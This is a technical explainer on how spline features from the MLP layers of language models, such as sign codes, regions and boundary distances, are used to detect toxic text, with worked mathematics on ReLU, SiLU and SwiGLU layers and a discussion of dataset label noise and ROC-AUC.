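# Spline features of language-model MLP layers for toxicity detection

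## Background: MLP layers, toxicity data and how detectors are scored

Spline features are a small set of numbers that describe how the MLP layers of a language model respond to a text. A researcher computes them from an existing model, without retraining it, and gives them to a simple classifier that decides, for example, whether the text is toxic. A spline is a function made of simple pieces that meet at their edges, and the method treats each MLP layer as a spline.

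### What a transformer layer does to a token

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of transformer layers then revises these vectors. Each transformer layer contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. The attention layer moves information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect an earlier "river". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward network, processes each token's vector separately, using the same weights for every token.

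Neither layer replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an output and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. For one token with residual stream $r$, a transformer layer makes two updates:

$$r \leftarrow r + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{norm}(r),\ \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad r \leftarrow r + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(r)).$$

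The norm step rescales a copy of the residual stream vector to a standard size before it enters an MLP layer. The geometry of regions and distances applies to this rescaled copy.

### The two MLP formulas

The older form of the MLP layer uses the activation function ReLU, which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, writes it as

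$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \max(0,\ xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2 .$$

Here $x$ is the input as a row vector, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are bias vectors. Each column of $W_1$ belongs to one neuron. Multiplying the input by that column and adding the neuron's bias gives a number called the neuron's pre-activation. If this number is above zero, the neuron is on and outputs it; otherwise the neuron outputs zero. $W_2$ turns the neurons' outputs back into a vector of the original length. In the model Shazeer experimented on, a token's vector has 768 entries and the MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, the four-to-one ratio that Elhage and colleagues describe as typical.

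Llama-type models use a gated form, with three matrices and no biases:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each neuron now computes two numbers from the same input. The gate projection, $W_{\text{gate}}$, produces the pre-activation, which passes through SiLU, a smooth variant of ReLU. The result is multiplied by the second number, which comes from $W_{\text{up}}$. "On" still means a pre-activation above zero, though a gated neuron that is off usually has a small nonzero output.

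Shazeer proposed this combination under the name SwiGLU. For a fair comparison, the gated layers had 2,048 neurons instead of 3,072, so that their three matrices held exactly as many weights as the two in the ungated layers. After full pre-training, log-perplexity (an error measure where lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, describe SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated variant and name Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 among the models that use it.

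### The idea and where it came from

A token's sign code at an MLP layer lists which neurons are on and which are off. All the inputs that share a sign code form one region of the layer's input space. Spline features rest on the hypothesis that different kinds of text send their tokens into recognisably different regions, or leave them at different distances from the regions' edges. A sign code has thousands of entries for every token, too many for a simple classifier, so the method reduces the codes and distances of a whole prompt to seven numbers per MLP layer. A model with 32 layers yields 224 numbers, however long the prompt. The last step, and the only one that needs labels, is training a small classifier such as logistic regression to learn which values go with toxic text.

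Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar proposed the method in a December 2023 preprint, *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Solves Toxicity Detection and Generation*. Randall Balestriero had already helped to develop the spline account of neural networks in general, which other work had applied mostly to images. Romain Cosentino and Sarath Shekkizhar worked at the company Tenyx. The paper appeared in 2024 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, with "Solves" in the title changed to "Helps Solve". Half of the paper concerns the attention layers, and the spline features do not depend on that half.

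### The texts

Most of the toxic text in the experiments comes from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, released a large set of these comments with human ratings for a Kaggle competition. The data card on Hugging Face lists six yes-or-no labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. A comment can have several labels, and one with none counts as clean. The copy in the catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments, and a label applies when the majority of a comment's annotators chose it. The sample counts from Balestriero and colleagues add up to 201,081 clean comments, so about one comment in ten has at least one label.

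Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built the *ToxiGen* dataset by having the language model GPT-3 write 274,186 short statements about 13 minority groups, half meant to be toxic and half benign. They prompted the model with example sentences of the kind they wanted. Because 98.2% of the statements contain no slur or swear word, vocabulary is of little use for detecting the toxic ones. Balestriero and colleagues insert toxic ToxiGen statements into ordinary documents to make harder test cases.

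The ordinary documents come from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection assembled for training language models. Balestriero and colleagues drew 20,000 samples from its validation set. They kept five sources for their experiments on telling kinds of text apart: computer code from GitHub, mathematical expressions, legal documents, biomedical abstracts and patents. These groups are small, ranging from 211 mathematics samples to 3,295 abstracts. The toxicity experiments use the Pile samples as non-toxic text. That label is an assumption, because the Pile has no filter for offensive content, as Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) points out.

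The rest of the non-toxic examples are about 15,000 questions from the Dolly data set. According to TensorFlow's entry for Dolly, thousands of employees of the software company Databricks wrote its records, which cover tasks such as brainstorming, summarising and answering questions. Databricks' Ali Ghodsi told Tech Brew that the writers were mostly men and that very few were doctors or musicians. Text written for an employer is likely to be polite, and it also differs from an argument on Wikipedia in many ways unrelated to toxicity.

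### Why "toxic" is a noisy label

*Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) reports Jigsaw's working definition of toxicity for a later Jigsaw data set: rude, disrespectful or unreasonable content that is somewhat likely to make a reader leave a discussion. Applying most of these terms requires judgement. For *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, a related release of more than 100,000 comments, crowd workers had to decide whether each comment was a toxic or a healthy contribution, a distinction that is no easier to define.

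In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) measured how far such judgements diverge on a narrower question. They asked at least ten crowd workers per comment whether each of 115,737 Wikipedia comments contained a personal attack. Agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They concede that there may be "no single true class" for a comment. A majority vote hides this disagreement, since a comment that six out of ten readers call an attack gets the same label as one that all ten do. When Wulczyn and colleagues trained their classifiers on the fraction of raters who called a comment an attack, instead of on the majority vote, every variant improved, even at predicting the majority vote.

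Some of the noise is systematic. The Hugging Face card warns that a comment with swear words will probably count as toxic whatever its tone or intent, even if it is a joke at the writer's own expense. A detector can therefore do well on the Jigsaw comments partly by recognising vocabulary. Raters also miss some toxic comments. Balestriero and colleagues looked through comments that their classifier had flagged but raters had labelled clean, and printed five. One is an obscenity with a letter changed, aimed at everybody, and another contains a homophobic slur. But the five also include a taunt about a sports championship and the question "What is wrong with you?", which a reasonable rater could label clean.

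ToxiGen labels each statement as toxic or benign according to the prompt given to GPT-3, but the output did not always match the prompt. Hartvigsen and colleagues checked the labels with human raters on 62 toxic prompts. Raters confirmed 67.7% of the toxic labels for statements generated by ordinary sampling, which produced about 95% of the dataset. The rest were generated with ALICE, a procedure that steers the wording to fool an existing toxicity classifier, and raters confirmed only 40.3% of the toxic labels for these. They confirmed 95.2% of the benign labels for ordinary sampling and 92.1% for ALICE. The sample is small, but it suggests that most readers would not consider around a third of the "toxic" statements toxic.

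### How to score a detector

A detector gives each text a score, and whoever runs it picks a threshold and flags everything above. The true-positive rate is the share of toxic texts that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean texts that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate over all possible thresholds, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a random toxic text outscores a random clean one, with ties counting half:

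$$\text{ROC-AUC} = P(s_{\text{toxic}} > s_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{toxic}} = s_{\text{clean}}).$$

A perfect ranking gives a ROC-AUC of 100%, and random scores give 50%. ROC-AUC requires no threshold and does not shift with the proportion of toxic texts. Balestriero and colleagues use it because their classes are very unequal in size. The Kaggle competition also used it, averaging the ROC-AUC of the six labels so that rare and common labels count equally.

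High values are easier to reach on Wikipedia comments than they may seem. Wulczyn and colleagues got 96.24% on personal attacks with a logistic regression whose only inputs were short sequences of characters.

A high ROC-AUC can also hide a detector that is nearly useless at a strict threshold. Suppose a detector ranks 100 toxic and 1,000 clean texts from most to least suspicious, in this order:

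| Position in ranking | Toxic texts | Clean texts | True-positive rate so far | False-positive rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 11–30 | 0 | 20 | 10% | 2% |
| 31–120 | 90 | 0 | 100% | 2% |
| 121–1,100 | 0 | 980 | 100% | 100% |

Pairing each of the 100 toxic texts with each of the 1,000 clean ones gives 100,000 pairs. The detector ranks a pair wrongly only when it contains one of the 90 lower-ranked toxic texts and one of the 20 high-ranked clean ones. That happens in 1,800 pairs, so ROC-AUC is 98.2%. If the operator tolerates a false-positive rate of 1%, or ten clean texts, the threshold falls in the middle of the 20 high-ranked clean texts, and the detector catches 10 of the 100 toxic texts.

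The general limit is easy to derive. If the true-positive rate is $t$ at a false-positive rate of $\alpha$, the curve can be no higher than $t$ up to that point and no higher than 1 beyond it, so the area is at most $\alpha t + (1-\alpha)$. For a detector with ROC-AUC equal to $A$ this means

$$t \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{1-A}{\alpha}.$$

At a false-positive rate of $\alpha = 1\%$, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 99% may detect no toxic examples, and one with a ROC-AUC of 99.5% may detect as few as half. Most real detectors do better than this worst case, but how much better has to be computed from their scores, not from ROC-AUC alone.

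Strict thresholds matter because toxic text is usually rare. In the random sample that Wulczyn and colleagues drew from Wikipedia's talk pages, 0.9% of comments were attacks. Suppose 1% of a million comments are toxic. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector in the table would send a moderator 1,000 toxic comments and 9,900 clean ones, so about ten in every eleven flags would be false alarms.

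## How an MLP layer divides its input space into regions

The division into regions is exact for an MLP layer with ReLU and can be derived in a few lines of algebra. Smooth activations, covered in the next section, complicate the formula for the layer's output.

### One hyperplane per neuron

Let $w_k$ be the weight vector of neuron $k$, which is column $k$ of $W_1$ (software usually stores it as a row). The neuron's pre-activation is

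$$h_k(x) = x \cdot w_k + b_k .$$

The inputs for which this number is zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. It is a line when inputs have two entries and a plane when they have three. The hyperplane is perpendicular to $w_k$ and lies at a distance $|b_k|/\lVert w_k\rVert$ from the origin. The neuron is on for inputs on one side and off for inputs on the other.

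A layer with $m$ neurons has $m$ hyperplanes, which together cut the input space into cells. Two inputs in the same cell lie on the same side of every hyperplane, so they have the same sign code

$$s(x) = (s_1, \dots, s_m), \qquad s_k = 1 \text{ if } h_k(x) > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0 .$$

The cells are therefore the layer's regions, and each region is identified by its sign code. Every region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, call sign codes "spline codes" and note that the codes of two regions that share a wall differ in a single entry.

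A list of $m$ on/off entries allows $2^m$ codes, but hyperplanes in a space of low dimension cannot produce them all. In $d$ dimensions the maximum is

$$1 + m + \binom{m}{2} + \dots + \binom{m}{d}.$$

*Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2024) plots an upper bound on the number of regions for layers with 50, 100 and 500 neurons. The bound grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the input, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. For example, 50 lines divide a plane into at most 1,276 regions, while 50 hyperplanes can divide a five-dimensional space into about 2.4 million.

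### One affine map per region

Inside a region no neuron changes state, so ReLU simply deletes a fixed set of pre-activations. Let $D_s$ be the matrix with the sign code on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by $D_s$ keeps the pre-activations of the neurons that are on and sets the others to zero:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = (xW_1 + b_1)\,D_s\,W_2 + b_2 = xA_s + c_s,$$

$$A_s = W_1 D_s W_2, \qquad c_s = b_1 D_s W_2 + b_2 .$$

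This is an affine map, which multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and then adds a fixed vector. Each region has its own $D_s$ and so, usually, its own map. Neighbouring maps give the same output on the boundary between their regions, because the neuron that switches there has a pre-activation of zero and contributes nothing. The layer's output is therefore continuous across the boundary, although its slope usually changes there.

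A function built in this way is an affine spline. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) developed the general theory for deep networks in *Mad Max*. They write ReLU as the larger of two affine functions, one of which is always zero, and show that many other network components are also maxima of affine functions. Fitting an ordinary spline requires choosing both where the pieces meet and the function on each piece. With a maximum of affine functions, the functions themselves determine where the pieces meet, so training the weights also positions the regions. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that a stack of such layers is also an affine spline.

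Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk built their theory around image networks. In *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024), they say that their analysis does not fully cover transformers, although transformers contain the networks they study as building blocks.

### A four-neuron example

Take a layer with two-entry inputs, no biases and four neurons, whose weight vectors are $(1,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. For an input $(x_1, x_2)$ the pre-activations are $x_1$, $2x_2$, $x_1+x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$. The four zero lines are the two axes and the two diagonals, and they make eight wedges:

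| Angle from the positive $x_1$ axis | Sign code | Example token |
|---|---|---|
| 0–45° | on-on-on-off | (3, 1) |
| 45–90° | on-on-on-on | (1, 3) |
| 90–135° | off-on-on-on | |
| 135–180° | off-on-off-on | (−2, 1) |
| 180–225° | off-off-off-on | |
| 225–270° | off-off-off-off | |
| 270–315° | on-off-off-off | |
| 315–360° | on-off-on-off | |

Only eight of the sixteen possible codes occur. The token $(3,1)$ has pre-activations 3, 2, 4 and −2, so its code is on-on-on-off. The token $(-2,1)$ has pre-activations −2, 2, −1 and 3, so its code is off-on-off-on.

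Let $v_1, \dots, v_4$ be the rows of $W_2$, so that $v_k$ is the vector that neuron $k$ adds to the output for each unit of its activation. With no biases, the affine maps for these two wedges are the matrices

$$A_{1110} = \begin{pmatrix} v_1 + v_3 \\ 2v_2 + v_3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{0101} = \begin{pmatrix} -v_4 \\ 2v_2 + v_4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The output for $(3,1)$ is $3v_1 + 2v_2 + 4v_3$, and the output for $(-2,1)$ is $2v_2 + 3v_4$. Only neuron 2 contributes to both.

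### Regions without biases are cones

In any number of dimensions, the regions extend outwards without end, as the wedges do. When the neurons have no bias, $h_k(cx) = c\,h_k(x)$, so multiplying $x$ by a positive $c$ does not change the sign of any pre-activation. A region that contains $x$ therefore contains the whole ray from the origin through $x$, which makes the region a cone. The token $(6,2)$ has the same code as $(3,1)$, but its pre-activations and its distances from the hyperplanes are twice as large. A token's length therefore affects its distances from the boundaries but not its code.

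With biases, scaling a token's vector by a positive number can move it into a different region. If neuron 1 had a bias of −4, its pre-activation would be −1 for $(3,1)$ and 2 for $(6,2)$, so doubling the vector would switch the neuron on. Biases also allow regions that are enclosed on every side.

Balestriero and Baraniuk counted regions in a small ReLU network with two inputs and 45 neurons in its first layer. All biases started at zero, so each neuron's boundary was a line through the origin, and the 45 lines divided the input space into 90 regions. After training, the first layer had 573 regions on average over ten runs, or 808 with batch normalisation, a rescaling step common in image models.

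### Normalisation and skip connections

In a real model, the MLP layer sits between a normalisation step and the addition to the residual stream (the skip connection). According to the appendix of *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, neither step affects the partition. The number of regions, the region of a given input, and whether two inputs share a region would be the same for $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ and $\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)) + x$.

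This is correct for the skip connection, because adding $x$ to the output changes $A_s$ to $A_s + I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and leaves every pre-activation unchanged. Whether it is correct for normalisation depends on the type of normalisation.

Llama and Mistral models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector $r$ by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learned gain:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(r) = \frac{g \odot r}{\mathrm{rms}(r)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(r) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}.$$

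In a layer without biases, the normalization's division doesn't change which region an input is in, because the regions are cones. The paper makes this argument, which would be enough if there were no gains. But $(g \odot r)\cdot w_k$ equals $r \cdot (g \odot w_k)$, so unequal gains tilt the neuron's hyperplane in the residual stream, making it perpendicular to $g \odot w_k$ instead of $w_k$.

Suppose the gains in the four-neuron example are 1 and 4. The token $(3,1)$ then enters the layer as a positive multiple of $(3,4)$. Its pre-activations are in the proportions 3, 8, 7 and 1, so neuron 4 is now on. The token $(1,3)$ has the code on-on-on-on with or without the gains, so two tokens that were in different regions are now in the same one. The number of regions stays the same as long as no gain is zero, so only one of the appendix's three statements holds for RMSNorm.

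GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and adds a learned shift $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(r) = g \odot \frac{r - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} + \beta .$$

None of the three statements is guaranteed to hold for LayerNorm. Subtracting the mean removes one dimension, so the remaining vectors may miss some regions entirely. In two dimensions, every token with unequal entries becomes either $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$ before gains and shift, so these tokens can reach at most two of the eight regions. The shift acts like a bias, adding the constant $\beta \cdot w_k$ to each pre-activation.

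This error does not affect the spline features. The published code reads the signs from the output of the gate projection inside the model's MLP module, where the input has already been normalised and scaled by the gains. The error would affect someone who multiplied raw residual stream vectors by the gate weights. With RMSNorm, they could correct it by using $g \odot w_k$ in place of $w_k$.

### Why a sign code cannot serve as a label

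Regions almost never repeat, so a detector can't work by listing the regions that toxic tokens fall into and flagging any text that lands in one of them. An MLP layer in Llama2-7B has 11,008 gate neurons and takes inputs with 4,096 entries. Each gate neuron defines a hyperplane through the origin, and together these hyperplanes can divide the input space into more than $10^{3000}$ cone-shaped regions. The toxicity paper states that each token will "almost surely" fall into a different region. One exception is the marker that opens every prompt, which has nothing before it to attend to and so always has the same vector and falls into the same region.

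A rough calculation shows that even very similar tokens are likely to fall in different regions. Suppose each neuron has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being on for one token and off for the other, independently of the rest. The probability that all 11,008 neurons agree is $0.999^{11008}$, or about 1 in 60,000.

Similarly, *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (2021) reports that in trained ordinary ReLU networks, the overwhelming majority of regions contain at most one training example, so nearly every example has its own code. In low-dimensional networks, however, examples often share regions. In Balestriero and Baraniuk's 45-neuron network, 20,000 training points shared about 205 first-layer regions, or 305 with batch normalisation.

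Measuring how much codes differ is more useful than looking for exact matches. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of entries in which they differ, which is 3 for the codes of the tokens $(3,1)$ and $(-2,1)$. Black and colleagues took tokens from the Pile's test set, recorded their codes in MLP layers of the language model GPT2-small, and grouped them by Hamming distance. One group in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. So a code retains a good deal of meaning even though it discards the size of every pre-activation. However, Black and colleagues only show examples of these groups and don't report a success rate.

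They also measured the density of walls between pairs of images in an image classifier, by dividing the Hamming distance between the two images' codes by the straight-line distance between their vectors. The density was slightly higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was statistically clear and did not appear in an untrained network. This fits the hypothesis behind spline features, although image classes are very different from toxicity.

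The share of neurons that are on is an even cruder summary of a code. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports this share for Wikipedia text in seven languages, with 50,000 tokens per language. The average ranged from 16% to 48% across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. When the signs were instead read after multiplication by the output of $W_{\text{up}}$, the share of positive values was within 0.2 percentage points of 50% in every layer, so it did not distinguish layers or languages.

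### One layer's regions and a whole model's regions

The regions described so far divide the input space of one layer. One can also divide the input space of a whole network by grouping inputs that produce the same codes in all its layers.

In a plain ReLU network the second layer's hyperplanes are flat in that layer's own input space. Traced back to the network's input, they fold wherever they cross a first-layer hyperplane, because the first layer applies a different affine map on each side. The inputs that share a second-layer code can therefore form a bent or even disconnected set, as Balestriero and Baraniuk observe. If the codes of all the layers are held fixed, the set is convex again. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves this. Within one first-layer region, the second layer's pre-activations are affine functions of the original input,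 so each on/off condition selects one side of a flat surface, and the same reasoning carries through the later layers. (A figure caption in *Mad Max* describes these joint regions as non-convex, which the theorem rules out.)

Attention complicates the picture. The weights with which a token draws on earlier tokens come from a smooth function, softmax, and they change with the text. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, begin with a case in which this difficulty disappears, a prompt of one token. The token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and the attention layer reduces to

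$$x \mapsto x + xW_V W_O ,$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are fixed weight matrices. This map is linear. If the MLP layers use a piecewise-linear activation such as ReLU, the whole model is a chain of affine and piecewise-affine maps, and it divides its input space into regions with one affine map each.

The theorem's formula leaves out normalisation. Ma and Wolfinger remark that RMSNorm without gains preserves the assignment of vectors to regions, which is true of a single layer but not of a stack. Suppose an MLP layer's output for the token $(3,1)$ is $(-2,1)$. Normalisation maps $(6,2)$ and $(3,1)$ to the same vector, so the output for $(6,2)$ is also $(-2,1)$. The skip connection adds this output to the original vectors, giving $(1,2)$ for $(3,1)$ and $(4,3)$ for $(6,2)$. If the next MLP layer has the same four neurons, then ignoring attention, $(1,2)$ has the code on-on-on-on and $(4,3)$ has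 the code on-on-on-off. Without normalisation, the two tokens would have had equal codes in every layer, because a bias-free ReLU network doubles its output when its input doubles.

For longer prompts, Ma and Wolfinger split the attention output into the part the token would have produced alone and the part due to the other tokens. The second part shifts the vector, often into another region, and the vector then continues through the same network. They label each region with the word the remaining layers would predict if the token attended only to itself.

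To test these labels, they used prompts such as one in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names and the model must say where the Louvre is. Most models wrongly named one of the two swapped cities more than 90% of the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the layer-20 label was the correct city in 13%, 28% and 36% of cases on three sets of prompts, while the model's final answer was correct in 2% or less. They chose layer 20 after seeing that labels around that depth tended to be factually correct. The result suggests that whole-model regions carry some meaning, but the experiment did not test the sign codes of single layers.

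Spline features use each layer's own regions and the vectors that reach that layer after attention has mixed in the context, so they do not depend on the single-token theorem. The surrounding text affects a token's code only by changing the token's vector.

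## What happens to the regions under GELU and SwiGLU

Balestriero and colleagues ran their toxicity experiments on Llama2-7B, Llama2-70B and Mistral-7B, which have SwiGLU layers. These differ from ReLU layers in two ways. The activation function is smooth, so the formula with one affine map per region is only an approximation. Each neuron also multiplies its activated gate value by a second number computed from the same input, which makes the formula wrong even for a gate that switches sharply.

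### SiLU as a ReLU with uncertain membership

Balestriero and colleagues discuss the activation function in a few sentences. They describe SiLU, which they call the sigmoid gated linear unit, as a ReLU whose region membership is probabilistic, and conclude that the affine formula is "an exact formulation of the MLP as used in LLMs". The reasoning comes from an earlier paper by Balestriero and Baraniuk, *From Hard to Soft* (2018).

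ReLU returns the larger of zero and the pre-activation $h_k(x) = x \cdot w_k + b_k$. Balestriero and Baraniuk treat the choice between the two as a guess about how the input arose. Suppose a biased coin decides whether neuron $k$ is off or on. If it is off, the input is a random point near the origin, and if it is on, a random point near the weight vector $w_k$. The scatter around both centres is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and the coin's odds of on against off are $e^{b_k + \frac12 \lVert w_k\rVert^2}$ to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the odds for someone who sees only the input:

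$$\frac{P(\text{on}\mid x)}{P(\text{off}\mid x)} = e^{b_k+\frac12\lVert w_k\rVert^2}\cdot\frac{e^{-\frac12\lVert x-w_k\rVert^2}}{e^{-\frac12\lVert x\rVert^2}} = e^{x\cdot w_k+b_k} = e^{h_k(x)} .$$

The squared lengths cancel because $\lVert x-w_k\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 - 2\,x\cdot w_k + \lVert w_k\rVert^2$. Odds of $e^{h}$ to 1 correspond to a probability of $\sigma(h) = 1/(1+e^{-h})$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function.

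A hard guess picks the likelier state. That is "on" exactly when $h_k(x)$ is above zero, so the neuron outputs $h_k(x)$ or zero, as ReLU does. A soft guess weights the two possible outputs by their probabilities:

$$\sigma(h_k)\cdot h_k + \big(1-\sigma(h_k)\big)\cdot 0 = h_k\,\sigma(h_k) = \mathrm{SiLU}(h_k).$$

For a pre-activation of 2, the probability of "on" is 88%, so SiLU outputs 88% of 2, or 1.76. Balestriero and Baraniuk also consider guesses between the hard and the soft one. These lead to the Swish function, $h\,\sigma(\eta h)$, where $\eta$ sets how sharply the function switches. Swish equals SiLU at $\eta = 1$, approaches ReLU as $\eta$ grows, and becomes the straight line $h/2$ at $\eta = 0$.

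GELU, the activation function of GPT-2, is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Equivalently, $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that the pre-activation $z$ would be above zero after adding standard normal noise.

### In what sense the formula is exact

For an MLP layer with SiLU and no second projection, the soft guess does lead to a true equation. Write $P(s \mid x)$ for the probability of sign code $s$, and $xA_s + c_s$ for the affine map that belongs to that code in a ReLU layer with the same weights. Then

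$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_s P(s\mid x)\,(xA_s + c_s).$$

This holds because each neuron's state enters the output linearly, so averaging over whole codes gives the same result as averaging neuron by neuron. But the weights $P(s \mid x)$ change with $x$ even within a region, so the layer is not affine on any region. The formula in Balestriero and colleagues' paper gives weight 1 to the region containing $x$ and 0 to every other, which is correct for ReLU but not for SiLU.

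The weights can also be far from 1 and 0. The token $(3,1)$ in the four-neuron example has pre-activations 3, 2, 4 and −2. If the neurons' states are independent, its own code receives 73% of the weight. The fifteen other codes, eight of which belong to no region, share the rest. In a layer with 11,008 neurons, even if each neuron had a 99% probability of being in its observed state, the token's own code would have a weight of only about $10^{-48}$. It would therefore be misleading to say that the token probably belongs to its region. The layer's output could still be close to that of a ReLU layer, since most of the weight would go to codes that differ from the token's own in only about 1% of their entries.

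The coin-and-scatter story is a way to derive the SiLU formula from ReLU, but it doesn't describe real inputs either. Without biases, it puts the odds of "on" at $e^{\frac12\lVert w_k\rVert^2}$ to 1, so every neuron should be on for more than half of its inputs. In the Llama-3.1-8B measurements mentioned earlier, the average share of neurons that are on is below half in every layer.

Balestriero and colleagues later softened their wording. In the December 2023 abstract they wrote that their results "do not rely on approximations", but they dropped this phrase from the 2024 abstract. In the body, they changed "exactly a ReLU" to "a ReLU", and in the 2024 discussion they refer to "the approximated model". They kept the sentence in which they call the affine formula exact.

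### How much an off neuron leaks

The difference between SiLU and ReLU has the same size for $z$ and $-z$:

$$\big|\mathrm{SiLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\big| = \frac{|z|}{1+e^{|z|}} .$$

The difference between SiLU and ReLU is zero at $z=0$, peaks at about 0.28 when $|z|$ is about 1.28, and then shrinks toward zero. A neuron with a pre-activation of −1.28 is off but outputs −0.28, and one with a pre-activation of 1.28 outputs 1.00 instead of 1.28. For GELU, the difference is $|z|\,\Phi(-|z|)$, which peaks at about 0.17 near $|z|=0.75$ and shrinks much faster. At a pre-activation of −5, a neuron outputs about −0.03 with SiLU and about minus one millionth with GELU. The difference is small for each neuron, but a layer has thousands of neurons, and their differences can add up or cancel.

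The size of the leak depends on the length of the input vector, although the sign does not. Multiplying a vector by a positive number $c$ multiplies every pre-activation in a bias-free layer by $c$, and

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(cz) = c \cdot z\,\sigma(cz).$$

Apart from the factor $c$ in front, this is Swish with sharpness $c$. Long vectors therefore meet an almost hard switch, and short ones an almost straight line. The effect is easy to see if the four-neuron layer uses SiLU:

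| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 (off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.24 | −0.09 |
| (3, 1) | 2.86 | 1.76 | 3.93 | −0.24 |
| (6, 2) | 5.99 | 3.93 | 8.00 | −0.07 |

All three tokens have the code on-on-on-off. The off neuron's output is negligible for the longest token, but for the shortest it is almost as large as the output of neuron 2, which is on.

In a Llama model, normalisation gives all vectors the same length before the learned gains apply, so the size of the pre-activations depends mainly on the gains and the gate weights. Multiplying a neuron's gate weights by ten and dividing its output weights by ten would make its switch ten times sharper without changing its hyperplane, its sign or the token's distance from the hyperplane. We therefore cannot tell from sign codes and boundary distances how closely a layer resembles a ReLU layer. *Confidence-Adaptive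 SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) makes the sharpness adjustable in models that send each token to a few of many MLP layers, called experts. The sharpness of the gate can vary with how confidently the model assigns the token to an expert.

At least one neuron seems to use the leak. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examines neuron 9634 in layer 31 of the language model OLMo-7B. The neuron's output vector points away from the word "again". On the token "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the gate's pre-activation is slightly below zero, so SiLU returns a small negative number. The neuron's second number is positive, so the product is negative. Multiplying the output vector by this negative product makes "again" more likely, even though the sign code lists the neuron as off. Gerstner and Schütze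 chose their neurons for ease of interpretation and did not remove this one to test its effect, so the example does not show how often models rely on such leaks.

### A hard gate still gives a curved map

The argument from *From Hard to Soft* covers SiLU, but not the product in a SwiGLU neuron. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) points out that, because of this product, gated layers do more than apply an affine map and then an activation function to each entry. The results on affine splines assume layers that do only that.

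Replacing SiLU with ReLU removes the leak and leaves only the effect of the product. Let $g_k$ and $u_k$ be neuron $k$'s columns in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $v_k$ its row in $W_{\text{down}}$. A neuron that is on now adds

$$(x\cdot g_k)\,(x\cdot u_k)\,v_k$$

to the output. Both factors are linear in $x$, so their product is quadratic. Take a neuron with $g = (1,0)$ and $u = (0,1)$. For the token $(3,1)$ the product is $3 \times 1 = 3$, and for $(6,2)$, which is twice as long, it is $6 \times 2 = 12$. Doubling the input quadruples the output. For $(9,3)$ the product is 27. The three tokens are equally spaced along a ray from the origin, so they lie in one region, and an affine map would have to increase by the same amount at each step. Here the increases are 9 and 15.

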